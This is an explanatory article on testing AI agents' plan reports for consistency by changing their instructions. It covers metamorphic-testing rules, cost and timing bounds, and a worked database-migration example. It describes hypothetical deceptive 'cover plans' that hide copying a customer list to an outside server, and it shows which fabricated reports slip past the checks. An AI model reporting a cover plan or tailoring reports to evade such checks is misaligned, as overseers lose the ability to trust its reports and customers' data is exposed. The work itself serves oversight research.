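# Checking an AI's reported plans for consistency when its instructions change

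## What is a plan report, and why check it by changing the instructions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, sending messages and spending money. People often ask an agent for a plan before it starts a long task. The agent's answer is a *plan report*, which describes the steps it intends to take, their order, what they will cost and when it will finish them. An *overseer*, either a person or another program, reads the report and decides whether the agent may go ahead. The overseer can test the report by changing the instructions, for instance by adding a deadline or a ban, and asking for the plan again. The overseer then checks whether the new report differs from the old one in the way a real plan would.

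### Where plan reports come from

The alignment researcher Seth Herd gave an early statement of the practice in 2024, under the name "do what I mean and check". Herd proposed that developers give a very capable AI the goal of carrying out instructions as the person meant them, and of confirming its interpretation with that person before doing anything of consequence. Herd's model is a good employee. When the boss first asks for a set of reports, this employee gives what amounts to a plan report, repeating back which reports they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish.

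In a comment on the 2023 essay *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* ("DWIM" is short for "do what I mean"), Herd had already said that such an AI should check when the consequences it expects pass a threshold the user has set, or when it has conflicting readings of the instruction. Herd also conceded that telling the system to be honest won't help if it is already deceptive.

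Coding agents have since made the practice common. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a "plan mode" in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. The agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan. In most sessions it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can accept the plan, ask the agent to keep planning, or rewrite the plan in a text editor. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes much the same mode for that company's agent, but it blocks the editing tools and not the command line, so the agent can still write to files. xAI recommends the mode for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, which are close to Herd's two conditions. OpenAI's *Best practices* similarly recommends planning first with its Codex agent when the task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe.

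Anthropic's lesson for engineers, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, includes a sample plan for a web page where customers can look up insurance claims. The plan lists the files that will change, the order of work, one risk and the tests that will prove the result. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) found a similar emphasis in plans that developers had saved publicly, which most often contained steps, file locations and tests. Their sample was small, with 85 plan files from 36,710 code repositories, and 66 of those files came from a single project. Anthropic's sample plan doesn't include a price or a finishing date, so an overseer who wants those may have to ask for them.

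### Why overseers rely on them

Reading a plan takes less effort than reading the finished work. One of the ten software practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) recalled that working without a plan had produced "a huge changeset that I cannot review". People also seem to give plans more thought than later requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users turn down 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some users who turn down a plan probably want only a tweak, since the "no" option sends the agent back to planning.

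If the user says yes, the agent can carry on in "auto mode", where a second model screens its actions in the user's place. The plan may then be the last thing a person reads until the work is done. (Plan mode is optional, and since August 2026 new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans start in auto mode, so plenty of tasks begin with no plan report at all.)

People often read plans quickly. Six of the ten people Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without close review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the code afterwards. Many checked whether the agent had understood the request but not whether its proposal would work. A list of steps does not show which ones rest on guesses. One interviewee described a plan that was impossible because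 the agent had missed a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

Involving users more may not fix this. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, in a simulated setting. Letting users correct the plan and steer its execution helped them fix errors, but it did not bring their trust into line with how well the agent had done. The researchers suspect that plausible but wrong plans misled people. Asking the agent to improve its plan may even make the problem worse. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small user study, found signs that a round of refinement raised people's trust without making them better at judging which plans were correct. An overseer therefore needs a test that does not depend on how convincing the plan sounds.

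### Four cases behind the same report

Suppose a firm asks an agent to move its customer database to a new system. The agent reports four steps:

| Step | Work | Days | Can start after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean the data | 3 | (at once) |
| B | Build the new system | 5 | A |
| C | Write the staff guide | 2 | A |
| D | Switch over | 4 | B and C |

It puts the whole job at 12 days and $14,000, at $1,000 per day of work. The firm pays for 3 + 5 + 2 + 4 = 14 days of work, but the job takes 12 days because B and C run at the same time. The longest chain, A then B then D, takes 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 days.

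This report is honest and sound if the agent has worked out the job, will do it this way, and has given figures that are about right. It is honest but poor if, say, the agent will do what it reported but cleaning the customer records will take eight days instead of three because they are full of duplicates.

It may also be a *fabricated report*, with no planning behind it. The request called for steps, days and a price, so the model produced text in that form, much as it could produce a believable street address for a house that doesn't exist. Or it may be an *unfaithful report*, which differs from the plan the agent will follow. The worrying case is a *cover plan*, a workable plan that the agent reports to hide the one it will follow. For example, the agent might also copy the customer list to an outside server during step A.

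These cases are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. A language model writes out a plan word by word whether or not it has worked anything out, so nobody can recognise a fabricated report from how it was written. The practical difference is that the parts of a real plan depend on one another, so a delay to the build also delays the switch-over. Agents also drift from their reported plans even when they aren't hiding anything.

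All four cases look alike in the written report. An overseer can check the addition and compare the figures with similar jobs, which will catch a careless fabrication and some of the poor plans. But the totals above do add up, and a current model can easily produce four numbers that add up. This kind of inspection cannot detect a cover plan, because the plan as written is workable.

Waiting for the outcome doesn't show whether the report was accurate either. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an agent can fail: it can depart from the plan it declared, or it can follow a plan that was wrong for the task. They point out that an observer can't tell which happened just from whether the task succeeded. An agent may also reach the goal by luck or by a route it never reported. If the database arrives on day 12, the firm still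 doesn't know whether its customer list went elsewhere on day 2.

### What a changed instruction adds

Metamorphic testing is a method for checking software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester runs the program on related inputs and compares the outputs using a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how the output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) applies this method to agents' reasoning.

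Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) give an example from a simulated household in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*. An agent instructed to find the toilet wandered through several rooms and took 367 steps. When the researchers added an intermediate goal, which should if anything have lengthened the trip, the agent took 113 steps. We can tell from this that the first route was longer than necessary, even without knowing the shortest one.

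An *instruction change* applies the same idea to a plan report. The overseer keeps the original as the *baseline report*, changes one thing in the task, and compares the new report with the baseline. A 12-day plan has to change if the firm now needs its database in 10 days, but not if it needs it in 20. An agent that has worked out its plan knows which steps depend on which, so it can work out the consequences of a change. The overseer can often work them out too. An agent that made its plan up has to invent the consequences from scratch and get them right. How hard that is depends a lot on how the overseer presents the change.

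The easiest way is to ask a "what if" question in the same conversation, such as "What would you do if the deadline were 10 days?" The agent still has its baseline report to work from, so the question tests whether it can revise a stated plan without contradicting itself. An agent that never planned anything may pass by editing that report, for example by trimming two days and adjusting the price. The answer is also a *self-prediction*, a model's statement of what it would do in a given situation, and by itself it is no evidence that the model would do it.

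*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) includes a benchmark of 41 questions about game-playing models, such as whether a model would change its plan if it knew where a diamond was. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), one model reads another's explanation of an answer and tries to predict how the other model would answer an altered question. An explanation's *counterfactual simulatability* is how well it supports such predictions.

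The overseer can instead open a fresh session and give the agent the 10-day job as a new task, without mentioning the old one. If the agent keeps no memory between sessions, it has no earlier report to match. Comparing the two reports then tests whether both come from the same way of planning. An agent that makes up its reports would have to produce figures compatible with the first set without seeing them.

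Checking a report by changing the instructions is noisy, because language models choose their words partly at random and two reports can differ even when nothing in the task has changed. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) show how much this randomness can matter in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* They had a language model configure a 5G base station in an emulated network, then tried to work out what would have happened in that same run under a different instruction.

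Their method replays the original run. To choose each word, the model adds a random number to the log probability of each candidate and picks the one with the highest total. The replay keeps those random numbers, estimates the network conditions from the record, and changes only the instruction. Over 100 test cases, the replay's average error for data throughput was 0.15, against 0.28 for a fresh run of the whole system with the new instruction, even though the fresh run used the full emulated network and the replay used only a simplified copy. An overseer who sees only the text of a plan report lacks the random numbers needed for a replay. One fresh session gives that overseer weak evidence, and several give better evidence.

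Neither method checks what the agent does. To check that, the overseer has to give the agent the changed task, let it carry the task out, and compare the new plan report with the *execution record*, a log of the agent's actions kept outside its own account. This is the most direct test for unfaithful reports because it shows whether the agent's actions match its report. However, it requires a full run, and a task that is hard to undo, such as a database switch-over, would have to be run on a copy, where the agent might behave differently.

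The result also depends on what the overseer compares. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares end states, so two descriptions of the same task should leave the same meeting in the calendar, whatever steps the agent took. In the database example, that comparison would miss the theft of the customer list as long as the new system ended up in order, but checking the log of actions might reveal it.

Researchers have examined many parts of this method, but no research paper since mid-2025 appears to have tested all of it by changing the instructions, scoring the new plan reports against the old, and checking whether the scores separate honest reports from fabricated and unfaithful ones. Informal trials may well exist on a forum or inside a company. The closest published work is by Wu and colleagues, who tested four planning models against four rules. One rule is that a stricter goal must never yield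 a shorter plan. For example, if finding a pillow takes 20 steps, picking it up should not take fewer. The average violation rate across the rules and models was 31.9%. The study looked for waste in simulated runs rather than dishonesty in reports, but its result is a warning that inconsistency may not indicate dishonesty, since there is no sign that any of those agents was being deceptive.

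## Which changes in a plan can be predicted in advance?

Usually nobody knows the best plan, so an overseer can't check a reported plan against it. But some facts about how plans change hold whatever the best plan is, so the overseer can work them out before asking the agent for a second report. For example, a ban on weekend work cannot make the cheapest way of moving a database any cheaper, and a late step delays the finish only if other work has to wait for it.

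### Testing without a known answer

In software testing, a *test oracle* is a way to decide whether an output is correct, and the *oracle problem* is the lack of one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) illustrates the problem with a program that finds the shortest route through a network. A tester can easily confirm that every link on the route exists, but when the network is large, it is much harder to confirm that there is no shorter route.

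Chen and colleagues ran the program again on a related question whose answer had to agree with the first. If people can travel every link in both directions, for example, the shortest distance from c to a must equal the shortest distance from a to c. In their worked example, a program containing an error returned a distance of 34 for the trip from c to a. They then ran the program on the reversed trip and on each of the trip's two legs, and together these runs revealed the error. Testers at the time usually set aside tests that had revealed no mistake, but Chen and colleagues used them as starting points for new ones. An overseer does roughly the same with a baseline report that looks fine.

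*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a metamorphic relation. Let f be the function that the program computes, X the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. A metamorphic relation over n ≥ 2 inputs is a set R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ containing the combinations of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) that a correct program could produce. Any combination outside R shows a fault. The tester picks one or more *source inputs* and builds the *follow-up inputs* from them, sometimes also using the source outputs.

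*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2025) gives an example with factorials. If a program returns r for n!, it must return r × (n + 1) for (n + 1)!. A tester can check this without knowing either factorial.

For a plan report, n is usually 2. The source input is the original task, the follow-up input is the task after the instruction change, and the outputs are the two reports. The overseer often needs to read the baseline report before choosing the change, because a 20-day deadline would force a change to a 25-day plan but not to a 12-day one.

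*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a correct program must satisfy its metamorphic relations, but that satisfying them doesn't make a program correct. A factorial program that returned 0 for every input would pass the test above, since 0 × (n + 1) is still 0. Similarly, an agent's plans can all be wrong and still be consistent with one another.

### Tests on solvers and learned policies

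A constraint solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, which is close to what a planner does. In *Metamorphic Testing of Constraint Solvers*, Akgün, Gent and colleagues (2018) describe a rule that also applies to plans: if a problem has no solution, adding another condition can't give it one. They report seeing both their own solver and other people's break this rule.

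Most of their tests of the solver, Minion, used a different relation. They wrote the same problem in two ways, for example with the condition |x − y| = z in one version and a table of every permitted combination of x, y and z in the other. Both versions have the same solutions, so Minion should find the same ones for each. They also compared the searches that led to those solutions.

To see how well this worked, Akgün and colleagues deliberately damaged the solver's code by altering an operator or deleting a line, then ran the tester ten times on each damaged version. The tester found every bug in at least one of the ten runs, and many took fewer than 25 test problems to find. But it missed three bugs in some runs, including one that it missed in eight of the ten. Two of the three appeared only when other constraints had already fixed several of the variables. This is a reason for an overseer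 to try several instruction changes, including some in combination, before relying much on a pass.

Akgün and colleagues also point out that a solver that labelled every problem unsolvable would pass all their tests. An agent that turned down every job would pass the equivalent test on plans, so the overseer should include some jobs known to be possible.

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to learned policies in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*. A policy is a program, here a neural network, that picks the next action from the current situation. The group tested one that drives a car through traffic in a simple highway game. Some crashes in this game are unavoidable, so a crash alone does not prove that the policy is bad. They therefore compared how the policy drove on busier and emptier versions of a road. If it gets through with an extra car ahead but crashes once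 that car is gone, the crash was avoidable, because the same driving would have worked on the emptier road. They replayed the same random events on both roads to make the comparison fair.

A second version of the test compares how often the policy crashes on each road. If it crashes more often on the easier road than on the harder one, it is doing worse on the easier road than it could. This follows because its crash rate on the harder road is at least the lowest rate any policy could achieve there, and the lowest achievable rate on the easier road is no higher than that.

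In the highway game, Eniser and colleagues could also calculate exactly which situations the policy handled worse than it could have. They found an average of 553.2 such situations by comparing crash rates, against 588.7 by exact calculation. In a game about landing a spacecraft, at least half of the policy's crashes were unavoidable, so a tester who only counted crashes would have wrongly blamed the policy for many of them.

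Eniser and colleagues recommend small changes, since even a weak policy will succeed if the road becomes far easier. They also list later deadlines and extra resources as ways to make a task easier, and an overseer can vary both. Their approach requires a person to decide which situations are easier, but Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues later automated that step for a standard class of planning problems in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023). These researchers could watch what the policies did, whereas an overseer reading a plan report has only the stated steps, costs and dates.

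### Why a constraint cannot lower the minimum cost

The most useful rule for costs has a short proof. Let P be the set of all plans that would do the job under the original instructions, and let m be the cost of the cheapest one. Adding a constraint removes the plans that break it and lets in no new ones. Call the set that remains P′ and its lowest cost m′. The cheapest plan in P′ was also in P, and nothing in P costs less than m, so m′ is at least m. (If the constraint removes every plan, the job has become impossible and there is no cost to compare.)

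The proof assumes that the same plans count as completing the task before and after the change, except those the constraint rules out. It also assumes that each plan requires the same amount of resources before and after.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes software that explains plans and has the first assumption built in. When a user asks why the plan does one thing rather than another, the software adds the user's alternative as a constraint and plans again. By definition, any plan for the restricted problem is also a plan for the original. In one example, two robots store pallets in a warehouse, and the best plan takes about 20 minutes. The user asks why one robot doesn't prepare a shelf at least eight minutes later, and the new plan takes about 27.5 minutes.

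The software also checks each new plan against the original problem, and an overseer can do the same with a second report. Suppose an agent priced the database move at $14,000, then at $9,000 after the firm banned weekend work. The $9,000 plan also satisfies the original instructions, so the agent could have offered it the first time. The lower price is therefore a reason to doubt the baseline report more than the new one.

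*CERT* (Ba and Rigger, 2023) reports the same pattern in database software. Before running a query, a database estimates how many rows the query will return and uses that estimate to choose an efficient way to run it. Ba and Rigger generated random queries, made each one stricter, and flagged any case where the estimate went up. One system estimated 20 rows for a query and 60 for a stricter version of it. Again, the error was in the first estimate, which rose to 60 after the developers fixed a double-counting error.

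Ba and Rigger used the method to find 13 separate issues in three widely used systems. Developers confirmed or fixed 11 of them and dismissed none as a false alarm. The method does not require running the queries, so it closely resembles checking a plan report before the agent acts. But a database calculates its estimates by formula, so they vary much less than a language model's.

### How far a reported cost may fall

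The cost rule applies to the lowest-cost plan possible, which agents don't always find. The rule therefore needs a tolerance, because an overseer who flagged every fall in cost would flag many honest reports.

Suppose the agent's plans cost at most (1 + e) times the minimum, so that with e = 0.2 they cost at most 20% more than the minimum. Let c be the cost of the baseline plan and c′ the cost of the new one, and assume for now that the agent estimates both correctly.

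- The baseline plan costs at most (1 + e) × m, so m is at least c/(1 + e).
- The new plan costs at least m′, and m′ is at least m.
- So c′ must be at least c/(1 + e).

For a baseline of $14,000 and e = 0.2, the lower limit is $14,000/1.2, or $11,667. A second report of $12,500 is acceptable, but one of $11,000 is not. The limit holds even if the second plan is wasteful, because waste only makes c′ larger.

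The agent may also misjudge what its plans will cost. Suppose each estimate can be wrong by a factor of up to (1 + d) in either direction. With d = 0.2, the agent might report a cost anywhere from $8,333 to $12,000 for a plan that really costs $10,000. Now c and c′ are only the reported costs of the two plans, and t and t′ are their real costs.

- The baseline report may be too high, so t is at least c/(1 + d).
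- The baseline plan costs at most (1 + e) × m, so m is at least t/(1 + e).
- The new plan can't really cost less than m, so t′ is at least m.
- The new report may be too low, so c′ is at least t′/(1 + d).

Together, these mean that c′ must be at least c/((1 + e)(1 + d)²). With both e and d at 0.2, the limit drops to $14,000/1.728, or about $8,100, so the overseer would have to accept a fall of 42%. If estimates can be off by a factor of 1.5 instead, which is quite possible for software work, the limit is about $5,200 and the test catches very little.

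The (1 + d) appears twice because, in the worst case, the baseline is an overestimate and the new figure is an underestimate. If both reports are wrong by the same factor, the errors cancel and the limit returns to $11,667. An overseer can make this more likely by stating the daily rate in both sets of instructions, or by comparing days of work instead of dollars. Asking for the new plan in the same conversation also helps, because the agent can reuse its earlier estimates. However, that makes the test easier to pass.

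Even with a tight limit, the rule doesn't cap how much a constraint may raise the cost, so a fabricated report can pass every time by stating a higher cost.

### Other rules and their conditions

Some changes limit how far the cost may rise, and others concern feasibility or arithmetic. Each rule has a condition that the overseer should check first.

| Instruction change | What must follow | Condition |
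|---|---|---|
| Add a constraint that the baseline plan already meets | If the baseline plan was optimal, it still is | The constraint doesn't alter the goal or any costs |
| Loosen a deadline | The minimum cost does not rise | The agent may still finish early |
| Add a constraint to an impossible job | The job is still impossible | The constraint doesn't bring extra resources with it |
| Make any change that alters the steps | The total changes by the sum of the changes in step costs | Every charge belongs to a listed step |
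| Add a constraint, then remove it | The original problem returns, with the same minimum cost | Nothing else has changed in the meantime |

The first rule covers non-binding constraints and follows from the cost rule. Adding a constraint can't lower the minimum cost, and the baseline plan is still allowed, so the baseline still has the minimum cost. The agent may still report a different plan, since another plan can have the same cost.

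If the agent is only near-optimal, the overseer can set both an upper and a lower limit on the new plan's cost. The baseline plan is still available at cost c, so the new minimum is at most c, and the new plan should cost at most (1 + e) × c. In the database example, with accurate estimates and e = 0.2, a plan reported in a new conversation under a 20-day deadline should cost between $11,667 and $16,800. If the agent answers in the same conversation, the upper limit falls to $14,000, because the agent already has a workable plan at that cost. Any increase then needs an explanation.

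Wu and colleagues use a similar rule for changes that shouldn't matter. They altered the furniture materials and lighting in a simulated household, and a shorter route after such a change meant that the original route was poor. An overseer could likewise change the name of the firm whose database needs moving.

The cost rule applies in reverse when a deadline is loosened. If the firm first demands the new database in 10 days and then allows 20, every 10-day plan also meets the later deadline. The minimum cost therefore can't rise, and the new cost should again be at most (1 + e) times the old one. This ceiling depends on the second plan being close to optimal, whereas the floor for an added constraint depends on the first. Errors in the estimates raise the ceiling to c × (1 + e)(1 + d)², by the same reasoning as before. The condition about finishing early matters because a deadline of "on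 day 20", rather than "by day 20", may rule out the old plans.

An overseer can also ask about several deadlines, say 10, 12, 15 and 20 days, each in a fresh session. The minimum cost should stay the same or fall as the deadline gets later.

The rule about impossible jobs is often most useful in reverse. If an agent reports a plan for moving the database in 10 days without weekend work, it can't consistently claim that a 10-day move is impossible when weekend work is allowed. This rule uses no cost estimates, so it doesn't depend on e or d. A change in the agent's verdict may still be an honest mistake.

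The overseer can check that the step costs in a single report add up to the total, but comparing reports reveals more. If the total has gone up by $2,000, the new report should contain steps that account for the increase. The step costs won't add up to the total if the report leaves out fees, discounts or safety margins, so the overseer should ask the agent to list these separately. Finishing times don't add up this way, because steps can run at the same time.

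Adding and then removing a constraint gives the overseer a useful control. If each request is made in a fresh session, the first and last are identical, so any difference between their reports is ordinary variation. If identical requests produce totals $3,000 apart, a $2,000 change after adding a constraint is little evidence that the constraint had an effect. The comparison is less reliable within one conversation, because the agent may find a better plan while working on the constraint and sensibly keep it after the constraint is removed.

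### How a delay passes through the plan

A plan's timing can often be predicted more exactly than its cost. In the 12-day database plan, the agent finishes cleaning the data (step A) on day 3, then builds the new system (B) while writing the staff guide (C). The switch-over (D) can't start until both B and C are finished.

Step C can start on day 3 and end on day 5. Step D can't start until B ends on day 8, so the guide could be as late as day 8 without delaying D. The *slack* of a step is how long it can slip without delaying the whole plan. C has 8 − 5 = 3 days of slack, and A, B and D have none.

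Now suppose the firm adds an instruction that its lawyers must review the finished guide before the switch-over. Neither the review nor the waiting time adds to the cost. If the review takes 2 days, the guide is ready on day 7, still before the system is ready, so the finish stays at day 12. If it takes 5 days, the guide is ready on day 10, so the switch-over starts two days late and the finish moves to day 14. A review lasting w days delays the finish by w − 3 days if w is more than 3, and otherwise not at all.

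A fabricated report might respond to the new instruction by adding 10% to everything:

| | Baseline | With 2-day review | With 5-day review | Fabricated: 10% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean the data | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3.3 days |
| B: build the system | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5.5 days |
| C: write the guide, with any review | 2 days | 4 days | 7 days | 2.2 days |
| D: switch over | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days | 4.4 days |
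| Finish | Day 12 | Day 12 | Day 14 | Day 13.2 |
| Cost | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $15,400 |

The fabricated report passes several checks. Its cost hasn't fallen, its step costs add up to the total, and its finishing time is correct for the steps it lists. That finishing time is also only about a day from the correct time for either review, so an overseer could attribute the difference to ordinary estimating error.

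The individual steps are more informative. The build now takes half a day longer, although the lawyers aren't involved in it, and the guide, which is the only thing they review, has barely changed. Asking about both reviews also helps. The two finishing dates should be two days apart, but an agent that always adds 10% gives the same date for both.

A further change can test whether the agent has worked out the consequences. With the 5-day review in place, the system is ready on day 8 but the guide isn't ready until day 10, so the build has two days of slack. A one-day delay to the build would have moved the original finish to day 13, but it doesn't affect the new finish on day 14. If the firm drops the review and asks for the database in 10 days, the agent has to save two days from cleaning, building or switching over, or reorganise the work. Writing the guide faster doesn't help. These questions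 are also more demanding in a fresh session.

### When an honest report breaks the rules

An agent can break these rules honestly if it learns something new from the instruction change. Suppose the firm adds the instruction "use the vendor's import tool", and the agent hadn't known the tool existed. The build time might drop from five days to one, and the cost from $14,000 to $10,000, well under the $11,667 limit. The true minimum hasn't changed, since the tool was always available, but the agent now knows about a cheaper plan.

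This is likely to happen when the overseer knows the field. Krarup and colleagues note that experts question a plan when they think they see a way to improve it, so a constraint from such an expert may well contain a hint. The overseer can avoid the problem by mentioning the tool in both sets of instructions and requiring it in only one.

A constraint can also change how the agent reads the goal. The baseline agent took "move the database" to include cleaning the data and writing a guide. If the firm now sets a budget of $9,000, the agent may reasonably decide that the firm wants only the system built and switched over, which costs exactly $9,000. This plan didn't complete the job under the original reading, so P′ is no longer a subset of P and the proof fails. Tight budgets and very short deadlines seem especially likely to do this, because they suggest that the firm would accept less. Listing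 the required results in both versions of the task keeps the goal fixed.

Sometimes the two estimates aren't comparable. In one pair of queries that Ba and Rigger found, the database estimated 2 rows for the looser query and 3 for the stricter one. The two query plans filtered the data at different points, so the database calculated the estimates differently, and the developers did not consider the mismatch a fault. Ba and Rigger therefore skipped any pair of query plans whose sequences of operations differed by more than one edit.

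An agent's reports can mismatch in the same way if one prices the work by the day and the other uses a contractor's fixed quote. But Ba and Rigger's filter would discard useful pairs here. A binding constraint often forces the agent to reorganise its plan, which is when an agent fabricating a report has to invent the most. It is probably better to keep the pair and ask the agent to cost both plans on the same basis.

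The tolerance fails for a planner that stops at the first acceptable plan, because nothing then limits e. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (Hoffmann, 2003) describes one such planner, called FF. It estimates its distance from the goal, searches for any situation with a smaller estimate, commits to the steps that lead there, and repeats until it reaches the goal. It then outputs the plan without looking for a shorter one. Krarup and colleagues say planners commonly return a valid plan that isn't the best one. Adding a constraint changes the path such a planner's search takes, and the new path may lead to a better plan.

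The household agent that took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when it also had to make another stop, is an extreme example. Its first route was more than three times as long as necessary, so e was above 2. An overseer who had assumed an e of 0.2 would have flagged a report of that route, even though the agent was not hiding anything.

An overseer can reduce this risk by asking for the baseline in several fresh sessions and using the lowest cost as c. That figure is more likely to be close to the true minimum, so a later drop in cost is less likely to come from a poor first search. It could also be an underestimate, but that only makes the check more lenient.

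## How is the check run, and when does a failure mean only poor planning?

An overseer who changes an instruction and gets a different plan report doesn't yet know whether the change caused the difference. Language models' reports vary from one session to the next, and honest agents make planning mistakes. To separate these possibilities, the overseer would:

1. Ask for the baseline report in several fresh sessions and record how much the answers vary.
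2. Choose an instruction change and write down the expected shift before asking.
3. Pose changes of several kinds, including some that shouldn't matter.
4. Score each new report on the direction of the shift, its size, and which steps moved.
5. Compare the failure rate with the rate under rewording alone.

### Baselines and predictions

Suppose the overseer of the earlier database job, with its 12 days and $14,000, asks for the plan in five fresh sessions, and the agent gives finishing dates of day 11, 12, 12, 12 and 13. The average is day 12, and the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about 0.7 days, so a later report of day 13 would mean very little.

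The overseer should also record which steps appear and in what order. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses similar measures for agents' actual runs: whether the agent succeeds each time, how often it takes each kind of action, the order of those actions, and what the run costs. If in three sessions the agent proposes building a new system and in the other two it proposes hiring a contractor, averaging all five reports is meaningless, so the overseer should first sort them by method.

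Writing the prediction down in advance guards against hindsight, because a fluent report can make almost any shift look reasonable. The prediction should cover which steps ought to stay the same and which ought to change. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wrote similar rules for forecasts in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model's answers break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the tester doesn't know which.

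For the database job, the changes and predictions might look like this:

| Kind of change | Instruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording only | The same task with its facts in a different order | Nothing moves beyond ordinary variation |
| Non-binding | "Finish by day 20" | The 12-day plan still works, so the cost should not rise |
| Binding | "Lawyers must review the finished guide for 5 days before the switch-over" | The guide takes 5 days longer, the finish moves to day 14, and the other steps stay the same |
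| Infeasible | The same 5-day review, plus "finish by day 4" | The agent reports that no plan can work |
| Reversed | "The lawyers no longer need to review the guide", in the same conversation as the binding change | The finish returns to about day 12 |

The infeasible request doesn't depend on anyone's estimates, since a job that includes a 5-day review can't finish in four days.

An overseer needs to test several kinds of instruction change because an agent can pass some of them without planning. An agent that repeats its baseline report will pass every rewording and every non-binding change. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) notes a similar weakness in its own tests, since a forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass three of the ten checks.

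Doing well on one check is also only weak evidence that a model will do well on others. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. GPT-4's rate of serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues later built a forecaster that corrected its own answers to satisfy a chosen check. It improved on that check but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not become reliably more accurate.

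### Making sure the change is a fair one

Some sentences that look like constraints change the task itself. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*. A red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the task is to reverse the stack. This takes four moves. It takes six if the solver must always move the yellow block immediately after the red one, and it is impossible if no stack may ever be more than one block high.

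But Huang and colleagues also include the sentence "You'd like to have all three blocks on the table", which replaces the goal, and the new puzzle takes only two moves. An overseer who assumed that added sentences never reduce the minimum number of moves would wrongly fail an honest planner here.

Faulty alterations are a common problem. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 62% of 967 manually reviewed test failures were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a problem with the altered input, such as a rewording that changed the meaning. Paleka and colleagues had a second model reject question pairs that lacked the intended logical relationship. An overseer could ask a colleague to screen changed instructions in the same way.

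The predicted rule may also be wrong. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) tested a small calculator with the rule that adding the same number to both inputs leaves the answer unchanged. The rule holds for subtraction but failed every time for addition, so they concluded that it did not apply to addition. Another rule, that multiplying both inputs by a number above 1 increases their sum, failed in the 1% of tests where both inputs were zero. If every agent fails a particular instruction change, the overseer should suspect the prediction first. The overseer can check it by applying the rule to a plan that a competent person has worked out.

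The phrasing of the new instruction also matters. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, adding a contrast with another scenario was the only alteration that made all seven models do worse. This suggests that the overseer should state the new deadline in a fresh session, without explaining how it differs from an old one.

The overseer should also ask for each estimate in the same terms every time. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models separately for the chance that something would succeed and the chance that it would fail. Fourteen leaned towards optimism. The sum of GPT-5.4's two answers differed from 100% by an average of 10 points, as if it had given a project a 70% chance of finishing on time and a 40% chance of finishing late. An agent with that bias would fail a comparison between its "on time" and "late" estimates without having made anything up.

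### Scoring the shift

Paleka and colleagues had to decide how much inconsistency to tolerate in models that forecast events. A model shouldn't be discarded for giving a candidate a 48% chance of winning in one run and 50% in the next, so they used scores that rise smoothly as the inconsistency grows.

Their first score treats the model's probabilities as prices for bets. If a model gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against it and profit whoever wins. The score is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. Let p be the model's probability that an event happens and q its probability that the event doesn't. The score is then

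−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. A check fails if the score reaches 0.01, roughly what a model gets for answering 50% and 60%. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057, because the same error matters more when the model is nearly certain.

The second score measures how many standard deviations the answers are from those of a consistent forecaster that estimates probabilities by random sampling. Each score puts different checks on a common scale, so their results can be added together.

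An overseer can use a simpler version of the second score for plan reports by dividing the gap between the reported and predicted shifts by the ordinary variation. The fabricated report that added 10% to everything gave a finish on day 13.2. The prediction for the 5-day review was day 14, so the report passes because it is 0.8 days out, or about one standard deviation.

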